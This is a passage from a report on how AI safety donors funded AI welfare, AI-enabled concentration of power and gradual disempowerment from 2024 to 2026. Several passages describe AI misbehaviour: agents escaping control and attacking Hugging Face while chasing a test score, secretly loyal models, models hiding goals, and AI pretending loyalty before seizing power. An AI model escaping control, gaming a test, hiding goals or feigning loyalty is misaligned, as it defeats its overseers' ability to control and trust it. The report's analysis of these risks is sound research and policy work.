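| Longview's 2026 call | Fellowships, career development, applied projects | No total; typical project grants of $50,000 to $2 million, research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year |
| Macroscopic | AI welfare, among several subjects | Up to $100 million in 2026 for all subjects together |
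| Good Ventures | Digital minds work, since October 2025 | None when it announced the change |
| Anthropic and other AI companies | Staff, assessments, fellowships | None |

According to Manifund, Longview's private fund no longer had a working page as of November 2026. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital minds in 2025* reports that the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligence. This is neuroscience funding, not AI welfare funding, though the work may eventually help researchers judge AI systems.

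Freitas-Groff, who manages Longview's fund, gave a rough breakdown of recent spending in the comments on Longview's summary of its work in 2025. About half went to field-building, 40% to research, a little more than 10% to work with AI companies, and about 10% to communications and other things. These figures are rounded and add up to more than 100%. Most of the field-building and research was about understanding AI minds. Only about 15% of all the money went to work on the role such minds might have in society, and he wanted to increase that share.

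A commenter who supported Longview's general AI fund did not endorse this one. The commenter cared mostly about which digital minds might fill the far future, and thought broad field-building would mainly recruit people to study whether today's systems are conscious. Freitas-Groff answered that he too was aiming at the long-term future, but that funders can target training programs only so precisely. A funder can choose to train lawyers or machine learning researchers and suggest topics, but the new specialists decide what to work on. This is a plausible reason to fund broadly while the field has so few people, though the specialists may not study what the donor considers most important.

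Longview's priorities changed somewhat in its second call, which closed in July 2026. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) asked for more work on what would make an experience good or bad for an AI system, which had received much less attention than whether such systems are conscious. It also asked how far to trust models' reports about themselves, and how society should respond if many people come to believe that AI systems have moral status. In the call itself, Longview wanted applicants who understood how digital minds relate to catastrophic risks from AI, so the new subject was still drawing on the people and concerns of AI safety.

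Meanwhile, AI companies had started their own programs. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Anthropic had supported *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* and hired Kyle Fish to work on the subject. Anthropic also arranged an outside assessment by Eleos AI, the organization Long founded, and gave some models a way to end distressing conversations. Its published description of the Claude 4 models included 22 pages, out of 123, on their possible moral status. Google DeepMind has also hired people to work on these questions.

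This makes independent money more important than you would expect from the small sums. A company could profit from denying that its products have feelings, or from encouraging users to grow attached to them. Long told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that people are especially bad at caring about unfamiliar minds "when there's a lot of money to be made by not caring".

### Good Ventures changes its position

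On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds that its staff recommended. Open Philanthropy was still deciding which of its programs should cover the subject and whether to open a public call. Good Ventures would also consider a few other kinds of work case by case, including right-of-center AI policy. Open Philanthropy did not consider these changes very large, because it was already directing more money from other donors.

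Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the reversal. Long and colleagues published their report five months after Good Ventures first declined, so a clearer argument may have helped. But new support from others fits Moskovitz's earlier comments better, because he had wanted other donors to help explain and defend the subject. By October 2025, three other funders had run a public call, and a leading AI company was publishing welfare assessments of its models. Good Ventures could now fund such work without becoming its main public defender.

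### Whether it takes resources from people

Mark MacCarthy argued in a 2025 Brookings Institution article that other problems deserve scarce resources more than the moral status of AI does. This is a weak objection to the spending so far, because the published sums are small. The $2.5 million of unfunded proposals in 2025 equals 0.25% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

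The objection is stronger when it concerns people, because a researcher who moves into AI welfare may leave other valuable work. Longview wrote that it did not want to undermine organizations working on other issues, and would consider whether work on digital minds suited an applicant's strengths. Some of the research is also about harm to people. People have developed delusions while talking to chatbots, including the belief that the chatbot is conscious, and better public information might help some of them.

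Others think the work could wait. In the discussion of Good Ventures' 2024 decision, one commenter expected little or no AI suffering before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and thought society could then study the question with much better tools. Another commenter gave the prediction about suffering a 75% chance of being right, which they found "not hugely reassuring". They added that by the time better tools were available, there might already be vast numbers of digital minds in a society changing too fast to reconsider how it treated them.

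The second commenter also saw a safety benefit. If researchers knew what a misaligned AI system wanted, they might offer it some of that in return for revealing its misalignment instead of trying to take control. A skeptic replied that the system would suspect a trick, and that deceiving it would probably be easier than making an honest offer it could believe. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that such deals would work. Still, the possibility gives a donor who cares only about human survival some reason to study AI preferences.

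### Whether it invites ridicule

*The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* compared interviewing a language model about its welfare to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky. A commenter on the 2024 decision had said that educated friends found the research very strange, and that a hostile journalist could easily write that rich people in Silicon Valley put imaginary robots ahead of human beings.

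Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure doubted that the subject would harm donors much. He thought intelligent people would understand why someone might study it, and that a movement that never asked whether the minds it aimed to control had moral value had "pretty seriously lost its path". Another commenter pointed out that the previous year's bad press had mostly been about work that Good Ventures was continuing to fund. That weakens the case for expecting a scandal over digital minds, but the field had received so little money by then that journalists had few grants to write about.

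AI welfare has become a more respectable subject since 2022, when Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine after he publicly claimed that one of its chatbots was sentient. In 2025, Google researchers organized a conference on AI consciousness.

Supporters can also avoid some ridicule by claiming less. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accused Anthropic of "jumping the gun" when it let Claude leave conversations, because this seemed to assume that the model was conscious and that its statements about itself were true. *Claude, Consciousness, and Exit Rights* replied that the feature makes sense without either belief. It has little downside, and it sets a precedent that companies can develop or abandon as they learn more.

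### Whether it makes AI harder to control

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, raised an objection that matters more to safety donors. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution", a document it uses in training to shape Claude's values. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that questions about its moral status and consciousness remain deeply uncertain. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, argued that a system trained this way may come to act as if entitled to freedoms and protections, and that controlling it "may well be impossible".

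He also considered the evidence circular. Anthropic trains Claude to express uncertainty about its inner life, so Claude's doing so isn't evidence of whether it has one. He thought consciousness probably depends on biology, because it seems to have evolved to help living things stay alive, and a language model has no body to keep alive. Shortly after Anthropic banned users from sustained and needless cruelty toward its models, he ruled out a similar approach at Microsoft "while I'm around", in an interview covered by TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

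Suleyman is right that a model's trained statements about itself are poor evidence. Many AI welfare researchers agree, which is why Longview asked for studies of when models' reports about themselves are accurate. His claim about biology is much less certain. In 2025 he wrote that there was "zero evidence" of AI consciousness. Long replied that the research Suleyman cited also found no obvious technical barrier to building a conscious system in the near future. Both could be true, since a lack of evidence for consciousness in today's systems does not settle whether later ones will be conscious.

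The claim about control remains largely untested. Suleyman pointed to the 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, and asked readers to imagine that the same agents believed people had imprisoned them unfairly. Such a belief might well give an AI system another motive to resist its developers. But the agents broke out while trying to raise their score on a test, and Suleyman did not suggest that they already believed they had rights. The incident is therefore better evidence that AI systems can escape control without such beliefs than that such beliefs would make them harder to control.

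Training models to deny having an inner life could create a different danger. A commenter in the discussion *Mustafa Suleyman's seemingly conscious AI post* wrote that if an AI system made a serious and sustained case that it was conscious, safety researchers should treat it as an emergency. Developers who had trained their systems never to make such claims might miss the warning.

Longview shares part of Suleyman's concern. In its 2026 call, it warned that "overzealous sympathy for AI models" could block measures to reduce risk, and it offered to fund studies of whether welfare measures create unintended dangers. Some conflicts between AI welfare and safety may remain even if that research goes well. The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred have argued that developers may seriously wrong a highly capable AI system by aligning it, but risk a catastrophe if they don't.

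## Funding against AI-enabled concentration of power, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 onward, some AI safety donors funded work on AI-enabled concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, which makes seizing power easier if that is what the developers intend. The Future of Life Institute started a grant program on this danger in 2024, and Longview Philanthropy asked for proposals in 2026.

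Power is already very unequal. In *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) pointed out that the three richest men had more than $1 trillion between them, and that almost 6 billion people lived in countries without free and fair elections. But more than 2 billion people lived in electoral democracies, no country earned more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earned even 1%. The worry is that AI could remove what keeps power spread this widely.

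### How AI could help a small group take control

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom can refuse, resign or warn others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the Oxford research organization Forethought, explains how AI could end this dependence. Two of its authors did most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy.

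More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough, if the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Military coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If autonomous weapons and robots replace many of those soldiers, a plotter has fewer people to persuade. AI systems could also replace officials who might refuse to spy on political opponents, workers who might strike, and eventually even the people who had supported the coup.

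AI systems could become loyal to one person without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military that fears a rival country hurries to deploy robots. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which comes first, so in some situations the robots would carry out the head of state's illegal orders.

Someone could also build in such a loyalty secretly. Once AI systems do most of the work of developing new ones, a company's chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. The loyalty might eventually reach systems that the military buys, and inspectors might miss it because the company could have much better AI than they do. In April 2025, Forethought still considered it very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, since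 this would take a lot of technical work by people who might object. Researchers had shown that models could hide their goals, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover.

A small group could also keep the best AI to itself. Forethought estimated that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies. Each copy could work every hour of the year, roughly five times as many hours as a full-time employee, so a billion copies would do the hours of about five billion employees. Rivals could keep one another in check if everyone had such systems, but rising costs might leave only a few companies able to compete, and a company whose AI can do AI research might pull far ahead. Within that company, AI systems might have replaced most of the researchers, leaving only a few executives or government officials with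 access to the best models.

Forethought recommended that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties, and that they let independent auditors search for hidden goals. It also recommended that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person commands enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Forethought believed these measures could make the risk very low if work on them began at once.

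A leader who wanted to seize power might remove these defenses. Forethought answered that a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement, and that other powerful people would resist losing their own oversight. It also expected many leaders to attempt a coup only if it were easy. That is plausible, but the defenses would offer less protection against the most determined leaders.

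Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* gives a very similar account of how AI could help a small group gain power, which suggests that Forethought's argument influenced it. Longview emphasized how long such a regime might last. Dictatorships can end when the ruler dies, a foreign power intervenes or the citizens rebel. A regime with overwhelming military and economic dominance would have less to fear from foreign powers or rebels, and AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals after the ruler died.

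### What the Future of Life Institute paid for

The Future of Life Institute's funding program *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* offered up to $4 million. The first review of applications began on July 30, 2024. The program was likely influenced by the criticism of 2023, when the institute assured AI ethics researchers that it too was concerned about economic concentration. Forethought's report cannot explain the program, because the report came out more than eight months after the review began.

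The Future of Life Institute defined power broadly, to include owning a decisive share of the world's money, labor or materials, controlling public attention and the news, and holding political authority. It worried about governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda, companies with more power than elected governments, and the possibility that superintelligent AI systems take control themselves. In *FLI announces 16 grants for problem-solving AI*, Emilia Javorsky, who directed the program's parent division, spoke mainly about the rich, saying that AI should not "further concentrate power within a handful of billionaires".

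The institute did not think free access to AI models was enough. It noted that the big technology companies had become very powerful even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives, and that the organizations with the most resources often benefit most from open technology. It was more interested in AI systems under public control, AI assistants loyal to their individual users, and ways to share income if human labor loses its value. It also wanted better ways to find out what the public wants, and legal remedies for abuses of power in the AI industry.

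The Future of Life Institute chose 13 projects. The largest published grant, $1,661,750, went to the nonprofit OpenMined, according to the institute's *OpenMined Foundation* (2025). AI companies train their models on material from news organizations, research institutions and others, who often get nothing for it. OpenMined planned to show that these suppliers could keep their data on their own computers, decide who may use it and charge for each query. This could give them more bargaining power with AI companies, but it would do little to stop a coup.

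Two Future of Life Institute grants paid for journalism. CalMatters, a California news organization, received $350,000 to investigate who controls AI development and to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions (Future of Life Institute, *CalMatters*, 2025). The institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) lists $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain influence in politics, information and the military. The institute has continued to fund journalism outside this program, and in July 2026 it published a $487,000 grant for reporting on topics including the relationship between technology companies and governments (Future of Life Institute, *Bureau of Investigative Journalism*, 2026).

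Other projects were closer to technical AI safety. The Center for AI Safety planned to invite research on safeguards that are hard to remove from published models. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, would simulate social settings, such as online discussions before an election, to test defenses against AI-powered manipulation. The Institute for Security and Technology and the Institute for Law & AI would advise US agencies on how to weigh national security in antitrust cases about AI. Two more projects were an index of how AI strengthens authoritarian rule, including in mature democracies, and a review of laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance.

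According to the Future of Life Institute's *Formation Research* (2025), Formation Research received $80,300 to forecast the chance of "lock-in", in which power structures become fixed for a very long time, and to build a test of how much an AI system adds to that risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Peace Research and Education Program* records another $350,000.

The total is uncertain. One count is $5.6 million, well over the $4 million the institute had planned to spend. The five grants with published amounts add up to about $2.76 million, so the other eight would need to average about $355,000 to reach $5.6 million, or about $155,000 to reach $4 million. Both averages are within the $100,000 to $500,000 range the institute expected for most grants, so either total is possible.

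### Longview's call for proposals

In October 2024, Open Philanthropy, the largest safety funder, recommended $15.96 million to cover part of Longview's operating costs (Good Ventures, *Longview Philanthropy*, 2024). In 2026, a Longview program officer announced a call for proposals in *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, which describes such concentration as possibly one of the most important and neglected problems in the world.

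Longview expected typical grants to start at $100,000 to $2 million a year and last 6 to 18 months. Two grants at the top of that range would, in a year, equal the Future of Life Institute's planned spending on its whole program. People who wanted to move into the field could also apply for career funding, usually for about three months. Applications closed on July 2, 2026. Longview listed twelve priority areas without ranking them.

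| Priority area | Examples of the work |
|---|---|
| Foundational research | How the danger might develop, which defenses matter most, new designs for institutions |
| Situation monitoring | Tracking changes in the relationship between governments and AI companies, including secret ones |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Detecting hidden loyalties and making it harder to tamper with models |
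| Frontier company policies | Limits on what AI companies supply to governments, published rules for government models |
| Law-following AI | Training AI agents to obey the law, deciding what they should do when the law is unclear |
| Oversight of AI in government | Purchasing rules, records of what AI agents do, tools for legislatures and courts |
| Misuse of autonomous weapons | Chains of command that do not give too few people control, international agreements |
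| AI-enabled mass surveillance | Model laws, disclosure of the data governments buy, less intrusive alternatives |
| Political economy | Taxation and redistribution after mass automation, alternatives to nationalizing AI |
| AI tools for citizens | Tests of models' accuracy and balance, tools for public deliberation |
| Building compute in democracies | Research on where computing capacity is and how that affects the concentration of power |
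| Field-building | Training, mentoring, events, books and other public resources |

Some of this work is technical. To check for tampering, a developer can calculate a short fingerprint from a model's weights right after training and give a copy to an independent registry. Anyone can later recalculate the fingerprint, and a mismatch shows that somebody has changed the weights. The method would not reveal a secret loyalty that existed before the first fingerprint, so someone also has to check the training data and process. Longview warned that a government could misuse such checks to control who trains models and how.

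Law-following AI is partly a legal problem. An official might give an AI agent an order that looks valid but that the agent predicts a court would strike down. Obeying may help the official break the law before any judge can act, but if the agent refuses, it substitutes its own prediction for a court's decision. Some dangerous orders may also be legal. Longview asked for research on such cases and for ways that AI systems in government could report illegal requests.

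The political economy area concerns how governments get their money. A government funded mainly by oil depends less on taxpayers and often becomes less accountable to them. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, its citizens might lose influence in the same way. Longview included this area because it thought a society that handles such changes badly would be easier for a despot to take over. People might also lose influence slowly without any group seizing power, which many researchers treat as a separate danger.

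Longview ruled out proposals that were partisan or aimed to influence elections. This limit is awkward because Forethought considered heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and criticism of a particular leader can easily look partisan. But it also makes it easier for people of different parties to support the same safeguards. Longview advised applicants to plan for the risk that others would misinterpret or politicize their work.

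Longview did not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026, so it is too early to say whether enough good applicants exist for a call this broad. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing Hadshar's article, Hadshar considered the article one of the few accounts of the overall risk. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed on February 1, 2026, offered newcomers advice, possible seed funding and introductions to funders.

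### How the two programs differ

The Future of Life Institute counted the power that AI companies already have as part of the problem. Longview asked for work on extreme power concentration itself, "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities". Its applicants had to explain how their project would address or defend against a specific way AI could lead to extreme concentration of power. They also had to consider what would happen if AI kept improving beyond the models of mid-2026.

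Several of the institute's grants would have needed a new justification under Longview's terms. OpenMined's payment system mainly addresses an existing dispute over who profits from data. CalMatters would have had to present its investigations as monitoring of AI companies, which Longview wanted, rather than simply as a study of corporate lobbying. Formation Research's work on lock-in fits Longview's call most easily, and it received the institute's smallest published grant, about a twentieth of OpenMined's.

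The institute was stricter about solutions than Longview. It wanted new approaches suited to AI and did not want projects that only strengthened existing limits on power. Longview was willing to fund ordinary checks and balances, since a stronger court or legislature could resist many kinds of coup. Longview's terms are better on this point, because a good defense need not be new. But the institute's broader view of the problem is also useful in practice, because the companies and officials who might later seize control would start with the power they have now.

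Unusually for a safety donor, Longview described AI safety as an "adjacent" issue. It used "AI safety" in a narrow sense, much closer to technical misalignment than to everything that safety donors now fund. The institute counted a takeover by uncontrolled AI systems as one more way for power to become concentrated, so it did not separate AI safety from concentration of power. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track also combined the two subjects, for example in its large grant to MIRI.

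In practice the two subjects are hard to separate. Auditing a model for secret loyalties and auditing it for misaligned goals both involve looking for hidden objectives. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Forethought's report, argued that a human coup would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep those systems under control. Forethought accepted a version of this point. It thought a coup might succeed for a while with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, until the systems took power for themselves.

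### Whether safety measures could concentrate power

Some proposals for preventing accidents and misuse would give a few people more control over AI. In 2023, Muehlhauser proposed licenses for chip clusters and advanced models. A government could use these licenses to keep out dangerous developers, but also to favor its friends. RAND advised letting fewer people handle model weights, which makes theft harder but also leaves fewer people who might notice an executive tampering with a model.

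The conflict is clearest in proposals to put all of a country's most advanced AI development into one project. Forethought acknowledged that a single project would face less pressure to race, could spend more on safety, and might be better at preventing theft by foreign spies and stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere. But there might be nobody outside the project who knew enough to check its AI for secret loyalties, and the government and military would depend on one supplier. Forethought recommended avoiding centralization unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. If a government went ahead, Forethought wanted courts, legislators and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

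Wide access to powerful AI has its own dangers. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post from 2026, argued that other developers would soon match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and that a smaller group could then cause serious political disruption. If AI also makes weapons of mass destruction much cheaper, someone may need enough power to keep the most dangerous systems from spreading. People who find this argument convincing do not expect everyone to have a powerful AI system, so they tend to ask how voters and legislatures could control a small number of them.

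Forethought proposed treating each ability differently. It wanted most people to have AI that is good at strategy, because a monopoly on good advice would help a plotter and wide access carries few other risks. The people who protect critical computer systems would get strong hacking tools before anyone else. Military research would remain closed to the public, but several government bodies would monitor it. Employees and auditors would have access to AI that can do AI research, to look for secret loyalties.

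This reduces the conflict with RAND's advice, because using a model does not require a copy of its weights. A company can keep the weights on a few well-protected machines while many employees, auditors and officials use the model through a system that records what they do. Some tension remains, since a thorough audit may require looking inside the model. Whoever runs the machines still has the final say over who can use the model.

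Longview invited ideas for regulating AI without concentrating power, and for making AI development secure without nationalizing it. It also told applicants to consider whether their work could increase other extreme risks, including the risk from power-seeking AI systems. These terms favor projects that reduce both concentration of power and other extreme risks, such as better audits, over a campaign to open up every model or a plan to hand them all to one agency.

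### Computing capacity in democracies

One of Longview's twelve areas is in tension with what safety donors used to say about competition. Longview argued that power is less likely to become dangerously concentrated if several allied democracies have the computing capacity for advanced AI and together stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. It thought "ambitious compute build-outs" in democracies would serve both aims.

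More computing capacity would probably speed up AI development, and rivals might respond by building more of their own. Open Philanthropy worried about races for technological superiority when it funded the launch of CSET in 2019. Muehlhauser left chip subsidies off his 2023 list because they might speed up AI. Longview did not explain why a race for computing capacity would now be less dangerous.

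Another reason for caution is Forethought's argument that coups could happen in established democracies, and that whoever seized power in the leading AI country might come to dominate the rest of the world. A large lead for democracies would protect people from foreign autocrats, but it would also make a coup in one of them more dangerous. Spreading the capacity across several countries would help only if the host countries had real control over it. A data center in Norway, for example, does little to limit an American company that can run it remotely and shut Norwegians out.

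The call was more modest than its argument. Its only example was research, not construction, on where computing capacity is and what that means for the concentration of power. Such research might show that building more data centers is a mistake. Longview could have made that conclusion easier to reach by asking applicants whether more capacity in democracies would help, rather than telling them that it would.

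### How likely the danger is

Neither funder gave a probability. Longview said it lacked detailed forecasts but thought hard-to-reverse steps could plausibly happen within five years. Forethought called the risk "alarmingly high" without quantifying it. Past coups are some evidence of how plotters succeed, but not of how often people would try if they no longer needed soldiers.

This makes it very hard to compare grants. Suppose a $1 million project would prevent one in a thousand AI-enabled takeovers. If the chance of a takeover is 1%, the project lowers it by 0.001 percentage points. If the chance is 0.01%, the project does a hundredth as much good for the same money. The project's effect is also a guess, so its true value could be even further from a donor's estimate.

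Donors had the same difficulty with misalignment in 2016, when Karnofsky had only rough impressions of the danger, but they funded research anyway. That is a reason not to reject this work for lack of a forecast, though it doesn't justify unlimited spending. Short grants to study the danger and watch for early signs make sense given this uncertainty, because donors can stop or expand them as they learn more. Longview's two research and monitoring areas fit that approach better than a large bet on computing capacity.

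Some attempts to prevent concentration of power could do harm, for instance by turning safeguards into a partisan cause or giving a government new tools for control. 80,000 Hours ranked extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but advised most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly for now, partly because badly executed plans could backfire. But it thought direct work was probably the best option for people who were well placed to help.

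## Gradual disempowerment and public reasoning, 2024 to 2026

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could also lose control of their societies without anyone seizing it, as AI takes over the work they do in the economy, culture and government. The idea has received a lot of attention but little dedicated money. Donors have spent much more on epistemics, or how well people and institutions form true beliefs and reason together, although the largest donor closed its forecasting program in 2026.

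### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people's labor and thought, so they have reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering. The dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

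In the United States, pay for labor has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money to buy it, and most people have that money because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and left people to do more complex work. If AI can do the complex work too, companies will pay less in wages, and what most people want will have less effect on what the economy produces.

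In culture, communities that adopted very harmful ideas tended to fail, which limited how far those ideas could spread. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most of what people read, such an idea could keep spreading even as it ruined the people who believed it.

AI could also end governments' dependence on officials and soldiers without anyone plotting a coup. A ministry might replace its officials because AI is faster and cheaper, and an army might automate because its rivals are.

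People could be richer than they are today and still decide very little. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people could not afford necessities.

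### A government that lives on AI taxes

A hypothetical government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. A general strike that cuts these taxes by a tenth costs the government $8 billion, or 8% of its revenue. Some years later, AI does most of the work, and the government collects $300 billion a year, $285 billion of it from AI companies and $15 billion from ordinary people. A strike that cuts ordinary people's taxes by a tenth now costs it $1.5 billion, or 0.5% of its revenue.

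This government can afford to be much more generous, and at first it may be. But it no longer loses much money if the schools get worse or the public stops cooperating. Most citizens now live on payments that it can cut, so it also has more power over them.

The AI companies supply 95% of the revenue, so their threats to leave have far more influence than a strike. The companies could use that influence to weaken rules that protect human jobs, and their wealth to persuade the public that such rules are old-fashioned. Voters who came to agree would elect politicians who sped up the change. People who lost economic influence would therefore lose political and cultural influence too, which would make the economic loss harder to reverse.

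Kulveit and colleagues warn that replacing lost wages with an income funded by AI taxes would leave people entirely dependent on the government just as it stopped needing them.

They compare such governments to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so, makes the same comparison. It exaggerates when it lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, since both are fairly rich. The two countries support the narrower point that a government with oil money can pay its citizens well and still give them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a change in revenue does not by itself determine how much say citizens have.

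### Whether the owners of AI would lose power too

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, disputed parts of the argument in detail. He agreed that people would stop earning wages, but argued that the income AI systems produce would go to the human owners of AI companies unless the systems owned property themselves. AI could invest that money for them. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. People with money would also still decide which cultural products succeeded.

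But owning assets does not always preserve power. Kulveit and colleagues point to the English landed aristocracy, which lost influence to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong starting position. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, gave the similar example of kings who became figureheads. These examples are imperfect, since the aristocrats lost power to other people, and English kings lost much of theirs through civil war and revolution. But shares have value only while a state enforces ownership, so Davidson's answer about the economy depends partly on whom the state still serves.

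Davidson's objection about the people at the top is harder to answer. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems are honest, the systems will warn them before they lose control, and such a small group should be able to agree on how to prevent it. Davidson therefore expected gradual disempowerment to leave a few people in power, unless the AI was misaligned. He guessed that everyone losing power despite successful technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

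Kulveit and colleagues base their argument here on competition. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that gives up some of AI's economic benefits may fall behind its rivals. The main question is whether this pressure would overcome leaders' wish to stay in charge, and neither side has measured how strong it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), an academic critique of gradual scenarios, also argues that the social mechanisms in these scenarios are not worked out in enough detail.

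Davidson then built the strongest version of the argument he could and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs. Their systems do not seek power, but they are not fully honest or loyal. People grow used to letting AI pursue its own aims and prefer systems that play down the long-term danger. People who worry about this use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Davidson doubted that AI would stay half-aligned for long, because millions of AI systems would be working to improve alignment.

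He also thought much of the work could wait, because the loss would be gradual and people would understand it better once it had started and could use AI to respond. *Memetic Capture* (2026) disputes this for culture, which shapes what people want. People whose values had changed might not feel they had lost anything, so they would not resist. This possibility is a good reason to start measuring AI's influence early, but it also makes the claim hard to test. People do sometimes notice such changes, as the many complaints about social media show.

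In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complained that even very smart readers accept the economic argument and then avoid its implications for the state and culture. Davidson discussed the economy, the state and culture, and his doubt that everyone would lose power seems reasonable. But he found it much more convincing that most people would lose influence while a small elite kept it, even if nobody in that elite tried to seize power. For most of the population, the two outcomes would be similar.

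### What this means for safety donors

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough. One company's AI might correctly follow an instruction to cut labor costs, another's to win a government contract, and a third's to sell more entertainment. Each system would be doing what it was told, but together they could still push people out of the economy, government and culture.

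Part of the disagreement with Davidson is about what counts as alignment. If an aligned system only has to do what its owner asks, gradual disempowerment remains a danger even after researchers solve alignment. If the system must also be truthful and look after people's long-term interests, it could help them notice and resist disempowerment. But companies might not build the second kind, even if researchers worked out how. Donors who fund only technical work are therefore relying on someone else to make sure companies use it well.

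Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human influence, and studying how to keep whole institutions aligned with people. Researchers could track AI's share of the economy or how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Governments could tax AI profits and require human oversight of critical decisions, though such limits would probably be stopgaps, since countries without them might grow faster. Other ideas include faster democratic processes, AI delegates for individual people, and better forecasting tools.

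*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how people use AI assistants in practice. It examines "situational disempowerment", a problem that is smaller and less permanent than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, and closer to what researchers can measure now. The two problems could be connected if teams of people and AI produced work that did not reflect human values but still outcompeted people working alone.

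Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. In 2016, by contrast, Karnofsky could name technical problems in misalignment research that people could start on immediately. The lack of such a list probably makes gradual disempowerment harder to fund, even for donors who take it seriously.

### The money for gradual disempowerment

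The clearest grant to the people who made the gradual disempowerment argument came in 2025, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $706,000 for the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group, Kulveit's group in Prague. The recommendation was about 2% of that year's round and included a $306,000 matching pledge. The grant was for general support, so the group could also spend it on unrelated research.

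Two new funds have since listed related subjects. EA Funds wants its Transformative AI Fund to support "post-AGI governance", meaning how to run a society in which AI can do most of what people can, along with technical safety, field-building and forecasting. The fund began with about $1 million, enough for six or seven grants at the upper end of its usual range. It had published no grants by November 1, 2026, according to Manifund.

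The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin has more money, with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. It names six subjects, including "AI's gradual effects on human development and social behavior." An even split would give that subject between €1.2 million and €2.8 million a year, but the fund chooses people rather than dividing its money by subject. Judging by its wording, the fund also seems more interested in how AI affects individuals than in whether governments still need them. Longview's call on extreme power concentration, which includes an area on political economy, is another possible source of funding.

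These sums are very small relative to the attention the idea has received. A peer-reviewed version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared at a leading machine learning conference, and in 2026 other researchers extended the argument to taxation, culture and everyday use of AI. The Prague group's grant equals less than 0.2% of the $409 million that, by Manifund's count, Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. This research needs few staff and little computing power, which explains some of the gap. Collecting economic and cultural data across many countries for years would cost much more, and none of the funds above has announced a program to do this.

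### Forecasting becomes a program, then closes

Forecasting already had donors when Kulveit and colleagues recommended it. In February 2024 Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official focus area with two full-time staff (Tereick 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). The team funded forecasting platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects that encouraged people to use forecasts in important decisions. It was most interested in subjects such as AI and biotechnology, where an error could be disastrous.

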